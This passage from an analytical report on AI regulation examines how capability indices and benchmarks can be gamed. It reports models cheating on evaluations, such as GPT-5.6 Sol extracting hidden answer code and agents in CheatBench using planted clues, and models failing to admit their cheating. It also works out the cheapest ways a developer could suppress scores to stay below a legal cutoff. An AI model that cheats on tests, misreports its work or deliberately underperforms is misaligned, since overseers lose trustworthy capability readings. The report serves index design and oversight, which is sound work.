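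Both scores are genuine, so a designer has to decide which one the index needs. If the index is meant to warn of what skilled users could do with a model, it should probably use the best harness people can obtain. It should use the same harness every time if its purpose is to track progress or compare developers. If the rule doesn't specify a harness, a developer in Astra's position could report either 63 or 100 without saying anything false. An evaluator could detect the difference by repeating the test, but only if the developer disclosed the harness.

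A developer can also keep adjusting the harness until the score improves on one test. That is gaming unless the same harness helps customers with their work. Evaluators can also cause jumps in scores by changing their own harnesses. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so earlier and later scores may differ even for the same model.

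Scores can also fall by accident. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between using its model through its own connection and through a standard one. When Epoch AI tested another Chinese model, GLM-4.6, through various hosting companies, the scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. Technical faults, apparently unintended, caused these differences.

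An evaluator must rule out under-elicitation before treating a low score as evidence of low capability, which takes good access to the model. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to running it with OpenAI's own harness. An evaluator without such help might get a low score and have no way of knowing why.

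### Time horizons and models that cheat

METR expresses capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

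| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can make the reading too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can make the reading far too high. Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

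METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's figures, when it could have been a check on them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

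This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it, because a model can game a reading by itself if training has taught it to pursue high scores. Under METR's usual rule, a developer that fails to train out cheating may even get a lower capability reading, though its model would also become known as untrustworthy.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily current agents cheat. Each task implies that the agent should do its own work, and most contain a planted clue leading to something it should not use. For example, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, while a nearby file contains the coordinates. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to open the file. The overall cheating rate is an average across ten categories, including mathematics, coding, board games and sycophancy. Sycophancy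 is scored by how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views.

Among nine agents, the overall cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47% and GPT-6 Sol at 72%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 75% for DeepSeek's model. Rates also differed widely between task categories. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol cheated on none of the coding tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 62% of the mathematical ones.

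Phan and colleagues deliberately gave the models opportunities to cheat, so these figures don't estimate how often models cheat on ordinary benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much lower rates in its own cybersecurity tests, where it had not planted such opportunities. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

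The wording of a task also affects how much agents cheat. In a chess task from another study, agents had to beat the best chess programs available. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating too, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. An evaluator could therefore change the amount of cheating, and with it the capability reading, by rewriting a sentence.

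It is less clear whether cheating will grow as models improve. Phan and colleagues found that some earlier models cheated less even when they found an opportunity, and NIST cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tests. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and suggests that training methods matter more. The comparisons use different models and tasks, so AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict the others.

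Whoever holds the full record of a test can best detect cheating. AISI reviews records by hand for its published capability results and also uses an automatic monitor. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. A regulator that receives only a final score cannot check for cheating this way.

### Figures that developers report about themselves

Anthropic's own models supply the ratings for its R&D Automation Index. The index could change because Claude is leading more of the work, because a newer model rates the same work differently, or because Anthropic changes its definition of "leading". Outsiders would not be able to tell these causes apart. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, since the index bears on the threshold for accelerating AI research that it kept in its policy. There is no evidence that Anthropic has manipulated the ratings.

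AISI's research gives some reason to be cautious about self-rating. When asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Admitting misconduct is a different task from judging who led a piece of research, so this result cannot show that Anthropic's ratings are wrong. But it does suggest that an index should not rely solely on a model's account of its own work. Outsiders could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same work themselves, if Anthropic gave them access.

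Incident counts are even easier to lower. A developer can define incidents narrowly, monitor its systems less closely or fail to report what it finds. Withholding a legally reportable incident would be illegal, but monitoring less closely may not be. It also carries less risk of exposure, because staff or victims might reveal a hidden incident but can't reveal one that nobody noticed.

An honest developer can also look worse by monitoring more carefully. Suppose its systems cause 40 incidents in one year and it detects a quarter of them, so it reports 10. The next year it improves both its systems and its monitoring, so there are only 30 incidents but it detects half and reports 15. The reported count rises by 50% while actual incidents fall by 25%. These numbers are invented, but METR describes a similar real case. It learned of some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour because OpenAI monitored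 its internal use extensively and shared what it found. METR took this as a good sign about OpenAI's practices, but the company would have scored worse on a simple count.

METR also warns that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be bad news if models had merely learned to evade detection. An incident count should therefore come with measures of how hard the developer looked for incidents and how many people used the system.

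### Which readings are easiest to move

The table ranks six common components by how easily a developer could move them, with 1 being the easiest. The ranks are a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured all six on a common scale. The rank for lowering training computation is the least certain, because distillation is routine but using it to match the very best models is presumably harder. The time horizon ranks as hardest to lower because an outside evaluator runs the test, although such a reading can still become unusable, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

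| Component | Ease of raising | Ease of lowering | Is it lawful? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure rated by the developer's own models | 1 | 2 | Usually, unless the developer misleads a regulator | Outsiders, if they can rate the same work |
| Benchmark run by the developer | 2 | 3 | Usually, unless a rule fixes the method | An evaluator who can repeat the test with the same harness |
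| Public leaderboard score | 3 | 4 | Usually, if the operator permits private testing | The operator |
| Time horizon measured by an outside evaluator | 4 | 6 | Depends on the terms of the evaluation | The evaluator, from full records of the runs |
| Incident count | 5 | 1 | Weak monitoring may be; hiding a reportable incident is not | Staff, victims and other affected parties |
| Training computation | 6 | 5 | Changing the training method is; false reporting is not | Cloud providers, unless the developer owns its data centres |

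## Calculating what it costs to move the whole index

A developer trying to stay under a cutoff can change several component scores at once, so the security of an index depends on the cost of the cheapest combination of changes that would work. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to find that combination. The index has five components, each scored from 0 to 100, and the regulator has published the weights.

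| Component | Weight | True score | Points added to the index | Cost figure $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.30 | 70 | 21.00 | 1 |
| Cyber | 0.25 | 60 | 15.00 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 0.20 | 65 | 13.00 | 2 |
| Biology | 0.15 | 55 | 8.25 | 4 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 80 | 8.00 | 1 |

The index is 65.25 and the cutoff is 62, so the developer has to lower the index by 3.25 points. (Strictly, it needs a hair more, because the duty begins at 62 itself.)

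### The cheapest way down

Suppose that lowering component $i$ by $d_i$ points costs the developer $k_i d_i^2/2$, in arbitrary units that include engineers' time, lost sales and the risk of a penalty. In coding, where $k$ is 1, lowering the score by one point costs 0.5 and by ten points costs 50. In cyber, where $k$ is 4, the same changes cost 2 and 200. Squaring $d_i$ makes each further point cost more than the last. This is plausible because a developer can lower a score by a point or two by choosing the weaker of two reasonable harnesses, whereas a fall of 20 points would need an explanation.

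The figure for coding is low because the harness can change coding scores so much. The high figures for cyber and biology are based on the assumption that outside evaluators repeat those tests.

Economists have used the same kind of cost function for this problem. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, used it to study people who change their behaviour to get a better score from an algorithm. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse predictions based on clean data when people can later manipulate the inputs at a known cost, including cases where that cost is quadratic.

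The developer wants to minimise its total cost while lowering the index by $R = 3.25$:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}k_i d_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i d_i = R.$$

One more point off component $i$ costs about $k_i d_i$ and lowers the index by $w_i$, so the price of an index point from that component is $k_i d_i / w_i$. If this price were 30 in cyber and 20 in coding, the developer could save money by taking less from cyber and more from coding. At the cheapest combination, the price must therefore be the same everywhere. Calling it $\lambda$ gives

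$$d_i = \lambda\,\frac{w_i}{k_i}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{R}{\sum_i w_i^2/k_i} = \frac{3.25}{0.14125} \approx 23.0.$$

Each cut is proportional to the component's weight divided by its cost figure. Björkegren and colleagues derive the same pattern for people whose reward rises steadily with their score. With a cutoff, the developer scales all the cuts by the same factor until the index is just low enough.

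| Component | Cut | Fall in the index | Cost | Cost of using this component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 | 2.07 | 23.8 | 59 |
| Cyber | 1.4 | 0.36 | 4.1 | 338 |
| Mathematics | 2.3 | 0.46 | 5.3 | 264 |
| Biology | 0.9 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 939 |
| General knowledge | 2.3 | 0.23 | 2.6 | 528 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 3.25 | 37.4 | |

Nearly two thirds of the fall in the index comes from coding. General knowledge costs the same per point to move but has a third of coding's weight, so a developer using it alone would have to cut that score by more than 32 points. Cyber has almost as much weight as coding but costs four times as much to move. Developers will target components that have a high weight and cost little to move.

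The total cost is $R^2$ divided by twice the sum of the $w_i^2/k_i$, so it rises with the square of the distance to the cutoff, $R$. Getting down to the cutoff of 62 would cost 5.5 for a model at 63.25 and about 227 for one at 70. If the duty costs 50, and a lower index has no other drawback, hiding costs less than the duty for models up to about 3.8 points above the cutoff. Quadrupling the duty to 200 only doubles that range, to 7.5 points. When hiding cost nothing, the range widened in direct proportion to the duty, so a heavy duty is less self-defeating when the cost of hiding rises with distance.

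The same calculation works for upward gaming, but with different cost figures, because a developer can lower its own coding score by trying less hard, while raising it takes money, training data or luck.

### What the designer can do with the result

Protection would help most where $w_i^2/k_i$ is largest. If the regulator specified the coding harness in detail and this doubled the cost figure for coding from 1 to 2, the minimum cost of an attack would rise from 37.4 to 54.9. Doubling the cost figure for biology from 4 to 8 would raise it only to 38.1. In this example, spending the security budget on a better coding test would therefore protect the index far more than spending it on biology, even if fear of biological weapons makes biology seem more urgent.

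The designer could also shift weight towards components that are hard to move. The best weights for this are proportional to the cost figures, which would give cyber and biology a third each, mathematics a sixth, and coding and general knowledge a twelfth each. Lowering the index by 3.25 points would then cost 63.4. No other published weights can raise that cost, because the developer can always lower every component by 3.25 points, which costs 63.4 whatever the weights are. This strategy, called *uniform suppression*, also matters when the weights are undisclosed.

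But the weights are supposed to reflect danger. With the new weights, the honest index for this model would be 61.7, already below the cutoff, so the designer would also have to choose a new cutoff. An index dominated by cyber and biology might also miss a model that was dangerous because it could write excellent code.

Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a simulation in which people could easily change the most informative behaviour in a prediction rule. An ordinary statistical rule had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulated their behaviour and 3,961 when people did. A rule that accounted for manipulation had an error of 1.9 when people manipulated their behaviour and 9.2 when they didn't. The researchers chose the example to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, so the size of the difference isn't typical. Still, a designer who gives less weight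 to everything developers can change should expect a less accurate index if developers are honest.

### When the cost curve has another shape

The cuts in the table are spread across the components because the cost curve is quadratic. If each further point cut from a component cost the same as the last, the developer would cut only the component with the most weight per unit of cost, which here is coding. That would push one score out of line with the others, which a divergence alarm is meant to detect.

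Gaming a component may also carry a fixed cost, because the developer has to tell someone to do it, and that person might object or talk to a journalist. If this adds 5 per component, moving all five would cost a total of 62.4. Moving only coding, mathematics and cyber, and leaving biology and general knowledge alone, would lower the total to 57.0.

Links between components can greatly reduce the cost of an attack. Coding and cyber tests may use the same harness, so a weak harness could lower both scores. If every point taken off coding also took half a point off cyber at no extra cost, the minimum cost of an attack would fall from 37.4 to 22.8. A designer who separately estimated the cost of moving each component would therefore overestimate the security of the index.

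### Estimating the costs

There are no reliable cost figures for AI benchmarks, but Björkegren and colleagues show how someone might obtain them. They recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. Participants had no reason to change their habits in some weeks, while in others the app offered randomly chosen participants money for changing one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message they sent. The more people responded to a given payment, the cheaper that behaviour must have been to change.

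The researchers also held focus groups to find the most effective tricks, then discussed with every participant how to change different types of behaviour. They compared this to hiring friendly hackers to find security weaknesses. Without this step, the cost estimates would have been too high, because people facing a real rule would eventually discover the tricks themselves.

A regulator could run a similar experiment on benchmarks by giving several teams of engineers the same open-weight model and paying each team a bonus for every point it took off one randomly chosen score without breaking the rules of the test. With quadratic costs, a team should keep going until the next point costs as much as the bonus, so the cut equals the bonus divided by $k$. If a bonus of 8 per point cut the coding score by 8 points and the cyber score by 2, $k$ would be 1 for coding and 4 for cyber.

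The experiment would miss some costs, because the teams would not risk prosecution or lose customers if the coding score fell. A developer that sells mainly to programmers might find a low coding score so damaging that its true cost figure was 5 instead of 1, and it would attack something else. The regulator might be able to estimate the commercial cost from sales after past benchmark results, but many other things affect sales.

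Asking developers what it would cost them to move the index would be much cheaper than running an experiment, but probably useless. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared costs measured in the Kenyan experiment with costs inferred from hypothetical survey questions. For the seven behaviours used in their main prediction rules, the survey figures all lay between 3.8 and 5.9, while the experimental ones ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. The survey overstated the cost of sending texts about a hundredfold and barely distinguished the behaviours that were easiest to change from the hardest. The survey respondents had no particular reason to mislead anyone, but an AI developer would.

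Even experimental figures can be very uncertain. Across all the behaviours they tested, Björkegren and colleagues obtained costs from 0.03 to more than 100 billion. The method infers a high cost from a weak response, so the largest figures mainly show that the payments hardly changed the behaviour and can't be taken literally as prices. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers also found the links between behaviours too noisy to measure and set them all to zero. A regulator with a dozen teams instead of 1,557 participants would have even more trouble detecting links like the one between coding and cyber.

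People also differ in how easily they can manipulate a score. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. If one AI developer had the same advantage over another across all five components, it would make the same cuts at a cost of 15.0 instead of 37.4. Whether developers differ by that much is unknown.

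Some errors in the cost figures matter more than others. If every figure is too high by the same factor, the designer will still know which components a developer would attack, but will overestimate the cost of the attack. If only the coding figure is wrong, and its true value is anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the cheapest attack costs between 22.8 and 54.9. A designer could reasonably use such estimates to rank the components, but setting a penalty only just above the estimated cost would be rash.

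Rough cost estimates can still be better than none. When Björkegren and colleagues doubled the assumed costs and ignored all links between behaviours in their simulation, the error of the manipulation-aware rule rose from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the ordinary rule's 3,961.

The regulator should also measure the costs before the trigger takes effect. Björkegren and colleagues describe a way to estimate these costs when people are already responding to a rule, but warn that the results then depend more on the model's assumptions. A regulator that waited would have to use the same manipulated data to estimate both the true scores and the costs of hiding them.

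### An index with no published weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no list of weights, but anyone can work out weights of a sort from its published method.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that a model $m$ with capability $C_m$ will on average achieve the following score on benchmark $b$:

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its value on the index, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's *slope*, $\alpha_b$, determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores.

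A benchmark's slope determines how sharply its expected score rises with a model's capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

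Real scores scatter around the curve, and some benchmarks are noisier than others. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise term $\sigma_b$, and assumes that scores have a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}.$$

This equals $\sigma_b$ for a model expected to score 50%, and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

If the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise terms are held fixed, the best estimate of a model's capability is approximately the value of $C_m$ that satisfies

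$$\sum_b \frac{\alpha_b}{\sigma_b^2}\,(y_b - \mu_{m,b}) = 0,$$

where $y_b$ is the model's actual score. The estimate settles where the gaps between actual and expected scores cancel out, with each gap multiplied by $\alpha_b/\sigma_b^2$. A score therefore pulls harder on the index if its benchmark is steep, and less hard if it is noisy.

Suppose a model scores 50% on each of four benchmarks, one as steep as ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and three as shallow as WeirdML (slope 0.08), and all four scores are equally noisy. Lowering the steep benchmark's score by ten points reduces the slope-weighted total by 0.21 × 10 = 2.1. At 50%, a model that is one index point less capable should score lower on each benchmark by a quarter of its slope, which is 5.25 percentage points on the steep one and 2 on each of the others. This would reduce the slope-weighted total by 0.21 × 5.25 + 3 × 0.08 × 2 ≈ 1.58. The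 ten-point drop therefore lowers the estimated capability by 2.1 ÷ 1.58, or about 1.3 index points. The same drop on a shallow benchmark would lower it by only about 0.5.

Epoch AI reports that the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a shift of 1.3 points equals about a month of progress at the frontier. The shift would also be hard to notice, because the uncertainty in each model's value is larger. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has an index value of 161.1, with a 90% interval of 158.7 to 164.4. But if a law set a cutoff at 160 and used only the central value, a fall of 1.3 points would put the model below it.

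A developer facing such a law would reason as in the invented index, replacing the weight with $\alpha_b/\sigma_b^2$. If the steep benchmark and a shallow one were equally easy to move, the developer would lower the steep score 2.6 times as far as the shallow one.

Most frontier models have more than four scores, and extra scores dilute the effect. With 19 shallow benchmarks instead of three, the ten-point drop on the steep benchmark would lower the index by about 0.5 points. The index is therefore easiest to move for models that few people have tested, which will often be the newest.

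The effect can also be larger than in the example if a model is close to the ceiling on many tests. On the ARC-AGI curve, the expected score increases only from about 96% to 98% as capability rises from 160 to 165. If that were the only benchmark, a developer could lower the index by five points by hiding roughly three percentage points of the model's score. Harder benchmarks reduce this weakness by keeping some of the best models' scores in the middle of the range.

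The noise term offers some protection against gaming. If only a few developers train for a benchmark, the scores should fit the curve less well, so Epoch AI's method would estimate more noise and give that benchmark less influence. Doubling the noise of the steep benchmark in the example would nearly halve the effect of the ten-point drop, from 1.3 index points to 0.7. But if all developers gamed the benchmark equally, the method would have little extra scatter to detect.

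A regulator would also have to commit to one version of the index. Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model as new results come in, so an AI model's value can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. The scale depends on two AI models, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new results changed the estimated distance between those two, every other value would move. Such shifts are harmless in a research tool, but in a regulation they could give a developer whose model was at 159.9 a new legal duty because someone had retested GPT-5.

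### Splitting a benchmark

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness in the method. It uses a model's average score on each benchmark, not its answers to individual questions. If someone splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the method treats them as separate evidence, which in effect doubles the original benchmark's weight even though the questions and answers are the same.

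Suppose the compiler of the four-benchmark index splits one of the shallow benchmarks in two, and both halves keep its slope and noise. Lowering the score on that material by ten points now moves the index by 0.9 points instead of 0.5. The effect is slightly less than double because the split also adds to the total evidence.

The paper described an earlier version of the method that had no separate noise terms. The newer version may correct part of the problem, since two short tests are usually noisier than one long one. But it can't correct all of it, because a developer may have trained its model especially well for that kind of question. Both halves will then show the same inflated result, and the method will treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

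This can happen without anyone splitting a benchmark on purpose, because researchers publish many more tests in some fields than in others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A developer could take advantage of this by paying for new benchmarks in areas where its model does well, or where it does badly if the developer wants a low value, even if each new test is sound.

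An index with explicit weights is safer in this respect. If the designer of the invented index split the coding test in two, the halves would share its weight of 0.30 unless someone openly decided to give them more. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting their model to individual questions instead, but question-level results are not available for many benchmarks. They also note that users can give more weight to the benchmarks they trust most. A regulator could use such weights to set an explicit limit on each subject's influence.

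### Avoiding a rating altogether

A developer may be able to keep a model out of the index, because Epoch AI includes one only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 is a perfect result. The rule is sensible because tests that are far too easy or too hard reveal little about a model. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 1.

Suppose a model has six scores: 0.96, 0.94, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Four are in the required range, just enough for a rating. If the developer raises the 0.88 to 0.91, only three are left, so the model loses its rating and drops out of the index. This could easily happen without gaming, and it is most likely with very capable models when benchmark designers have not kept up.

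Withholding results would be simpler, but it works poorly for a model that anyone can use, because outsiders can test it themselves. It works much better for a model the developer uses only internally or supplies to a few customers, since outsiders may be unable to produce four scores.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. A model built for cyberattacks could therefore be dangerous yet fall well below a cutoff on that index, even if its developer reported every score honestly. Epoch AI also publishes a separate cyber index, which can include models that do not qualify for the general one.

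The index value also depends on how the compiler handles conflicting results. When Ho and colleagues had several scores for a model under different test settings, they used the highest. In a warning index, this rule defends well against under-elicitation, because a developer's low score has no effect once an outsider has obtained a higher one. But a developer that wants a high value can benefit from trying many settings and publishing the best score.

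A law could treat an unrated model as if it had reached the cutoff until its developer supplied enough results. It would need to exempt small models, since nobody will ever test most of them on four benchmarks, and it could use training computation to decide which models are exempt.

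## Deciding whether to keep the weights secret

A developer that knows the weights of the worked index can get below the cutoff at a cost of 37.4, mostly by lowering its coding score. If the compiler kept the weights secret until it had taken the readings, the developer would have to choose its cuts without knowing which scores matter most.

Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who cannot predict which part of the syllabus will come up have to study all of it (recounted in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*). Bevan and Hood applied the same reasoning to English hospitals in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. The National Health Service scored hospitals on published lists of precisely defined indicators, and hospitals gamed them. Bevan and Hood proposed "more randomness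 in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency".

American law schools show what can happen when the weights are public. The magazine U.S. News published the formula for its law school ranking, which gave 40% to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to faculty resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score of admitted students, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

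### Why random weights can balance effort

Ederer and colleagues examine the idea in a model of an employer and a worker with two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer does not know which, and she wants both done. If she pays the same published rate for each, the worker puts all his effort into the easier one, however small the difference. Offering a choice of contracts does not solve the problem, because a contract that pays extra for one task, intended for workers who find that task hard, is even more attractive to those who find it easy.

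Now suppose the employer commits to tossing a coin to decide whether pay depends mainly on task 1 or task 2. The worker has to divide his effort between the tasks before he knows the result. If he neglects one task, his pay may depend mainly on that one, so a worker who dislikes risk does some of both.

How evenly he works depends on how much he dislikes risk. Let $h$ be the number of times more costly the harder task is, $p$ the rate of pay for the task that the coin favours, $s$ the fraction of that rate paid for the other task, and $r$ the worker's aversion to risk. As long as he does some of both, the gap between his efforts is

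$$\frac{1}{r\,p\,(1-s)}\,\ln\frac{h-s}{1-sh}.$$

Suppose each unit of work on the harder task is 1.25 times as burdensome as a unit on the easier one, and the task that wins the toss is paid at a rate of 2.25 while the other is unpaid. With $r = 1$, the worker puts 0.50 units into the easier task and 0.40 into the harder one. With $r = 0.1$, he puts nearly 1.00 into the easier task and almost nothing into the harder one, which is about what a published equal rate would achieve for the same total burden.

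The employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk. In this example the coin toss adds little risk, because a worker with balanced efforts earns much the same either way. Measurement error adds more, because his pay depends on one imperfect measurement, rewarded at a high rate, instead of two rewarded at a lower rate. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, the compensation for that risk is about 2.5 times as large.

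Secrecy beats every published contract in the model if the worker's hidden preference between the tasks is slight. It also does so if he is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate, or if the measurement errors are so small or so closely correlated that basing pay on both tasks would hardly reduce risk. A published contract does better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the tasks are equally hard, if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer cares less about balance than the worker cares about avoiding the harder task. These results cover only simple pay formulas. Ederer and colleagues accept that a complicated published contract could in theory do better than secrecy, but they think people would struggle to understand it.

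For an index designer, the condition about knowledge is probably the most important. A regulator that has paid teams of engineers to lower benchmark scores, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would know roughly which components are easy to manipulate and could set published weights accordingly. Secrecy is more useful to a regulator that hasn't done this work.

### Private benchmarks

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a related kind of secrecy, in which an evaluator hides the tests themselves. The evaluator wants AI models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, but it cares only about its published score, so it trains its model for whatever it expects the evaluator to test.

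Their theorem on published fixed tests states that if the evaluator's tasks leave out anything relevant, no such test can guarantee the best result for society. The proof constructs a case in which an untested task matters enormously and requires a different model, so the developer's best response to the test falls short. This doesn't show that every published benchmark leads developers badly astray.

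If the evaluator instead draws one of its tasks at random after the developer has chosen its model, the developer trains for the average of all the tasks it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best result is at most $4B$ times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between two models on any task. With scores from 0 to 1, a developer whose beliefs put 10% of the importance in the wrong place could fall short by up to 0.4. At 25% the limit reaches 1, which is the whole scale, so it no longer rules out any shortfall.

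The protection weakens as the developer sees which tasks the evaluator uses. If $N$ tasks matter and the developer has seen $m$ draws, the limit on the shortfall becomes

$$\frac{4Bm}{m+N},$$

assuming that the developer knew all the tasks and began with accurate beliefs about their importance. With 400 tasks and eight published each round, this limit is 0.67 after ten rounds and passes 1 in the seventeenth. The real shortfall could grow much more slowly, since this is only an upper limit.

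Publishing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. Truong and colleagues offer a formula for balancing the two. Suppose task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale and the evaluator corrects a tenth of its test mix each round. Under the formula, the evaluator would draw only about two of the 400 tasks at a time. The resulting score would have a standard deviation of 21 points, which is far too imprecise for a legal cutoff.

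The researchers also ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which used four of the skills. A simulated developer divided a fixed training budget among all eight. When the developer knew about all the skills and had enough sample tasks, random testing brought it close to the best result for society, while a published fixed test led it to concentrate on the four skills that the evaluator knew.

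This success depends on the developer training for the other four skills because it thinks the evaluator might test them, although the evaluator can't. Over 200 simulated rounds, the developer learned from the published tasks, and its training drifted away from what society needed. The drift was faster when the evaluator published more tasks. When the evaluator kept adding tasks to fill its gaps, the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but no real developer took part, so it doesn't show how companies would respond.

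### A developer that wants a low score

The worker in the first model and the developer in the second both want high scores. The examination analogy relies on that assumption, because the best way to do well on unseen questions is to learn the subject. Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a student who wants to fail, since they can give wrong answers without knowing the questions in advance.

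A developer trying to stay under a cutoff can lower its score without knowing the weights, by using a poor harness or putting less effort into every test. Raising a score on unknown tests is harder because the developer has to make its model broadly capable, which is expensive and is also what the evaluator wants. Secrecy still makes it harder to lower a score precisely, and the worked index shows how much that helps.

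Suppose the developer knows its honest scores and its honest index of 65.25, perhaps because the compiler gave it a provisional result, but not the weights. It guesses that all five weights are equal, so it cuts coding and general knowledge by 5.4 points each, mathematics by 2.7, and cyber and biology by 1.4 each. This costs 44.0 instead of 37.4. The index still falls by the full 3.25 points, but only because the developer cuts coding too little and general knowledge too much, and the two errors happen to cancel out. With different weights, the same cuts might have left the index above the cutoff.

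Uniform suppression works whatever the weights are, so the developer doesn't need to guess them. It costs 63.4, so if the developer knows how far the index has to fall, secrecy can raise the cost by a factor of at most 1.7.

A developer in this position can do better by cutting high scores more than low ones. It can cut each score by 0.1813 times the honest score, minus 8.58. The weighted average cut is then 0.1813 times the honest index, minus 8.58. This equals 3.25 for any weights that produce an honest index of 65.25. General knowledge falls by 5.9 points and biology by only 1.4. The total cost is 50.7, about 1.4 times the cost with published weights.

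Keeping the honest index secret from the developer as well would help more. A developer that knew only the cutoff could be certain of staying under it only by bringing every score down to 62. This would take 8 points off coding, 3 off mathematics and 18 off general knowledge, at a cost of 203. Few developers would accept that for certainty when a reasonable guess costs far less. A developer that assumed equal weights would estimate its index at 66 and lower it by four points at a cost of 66.7, which would again be enough.

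| What the developer knows | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Uses the cheapest combination of cuts | 37.4 |
| Its honest index | Guesses that the weights are equal | 44.0, without certainty |
| Its honest index | Cuts high scores more than low ones | 50.7 |
| Its honest index | Lowers every score by 3.25 | 63.4 |
| Only the cutoff and its own scores | Brings every score down to 62 | 203 |

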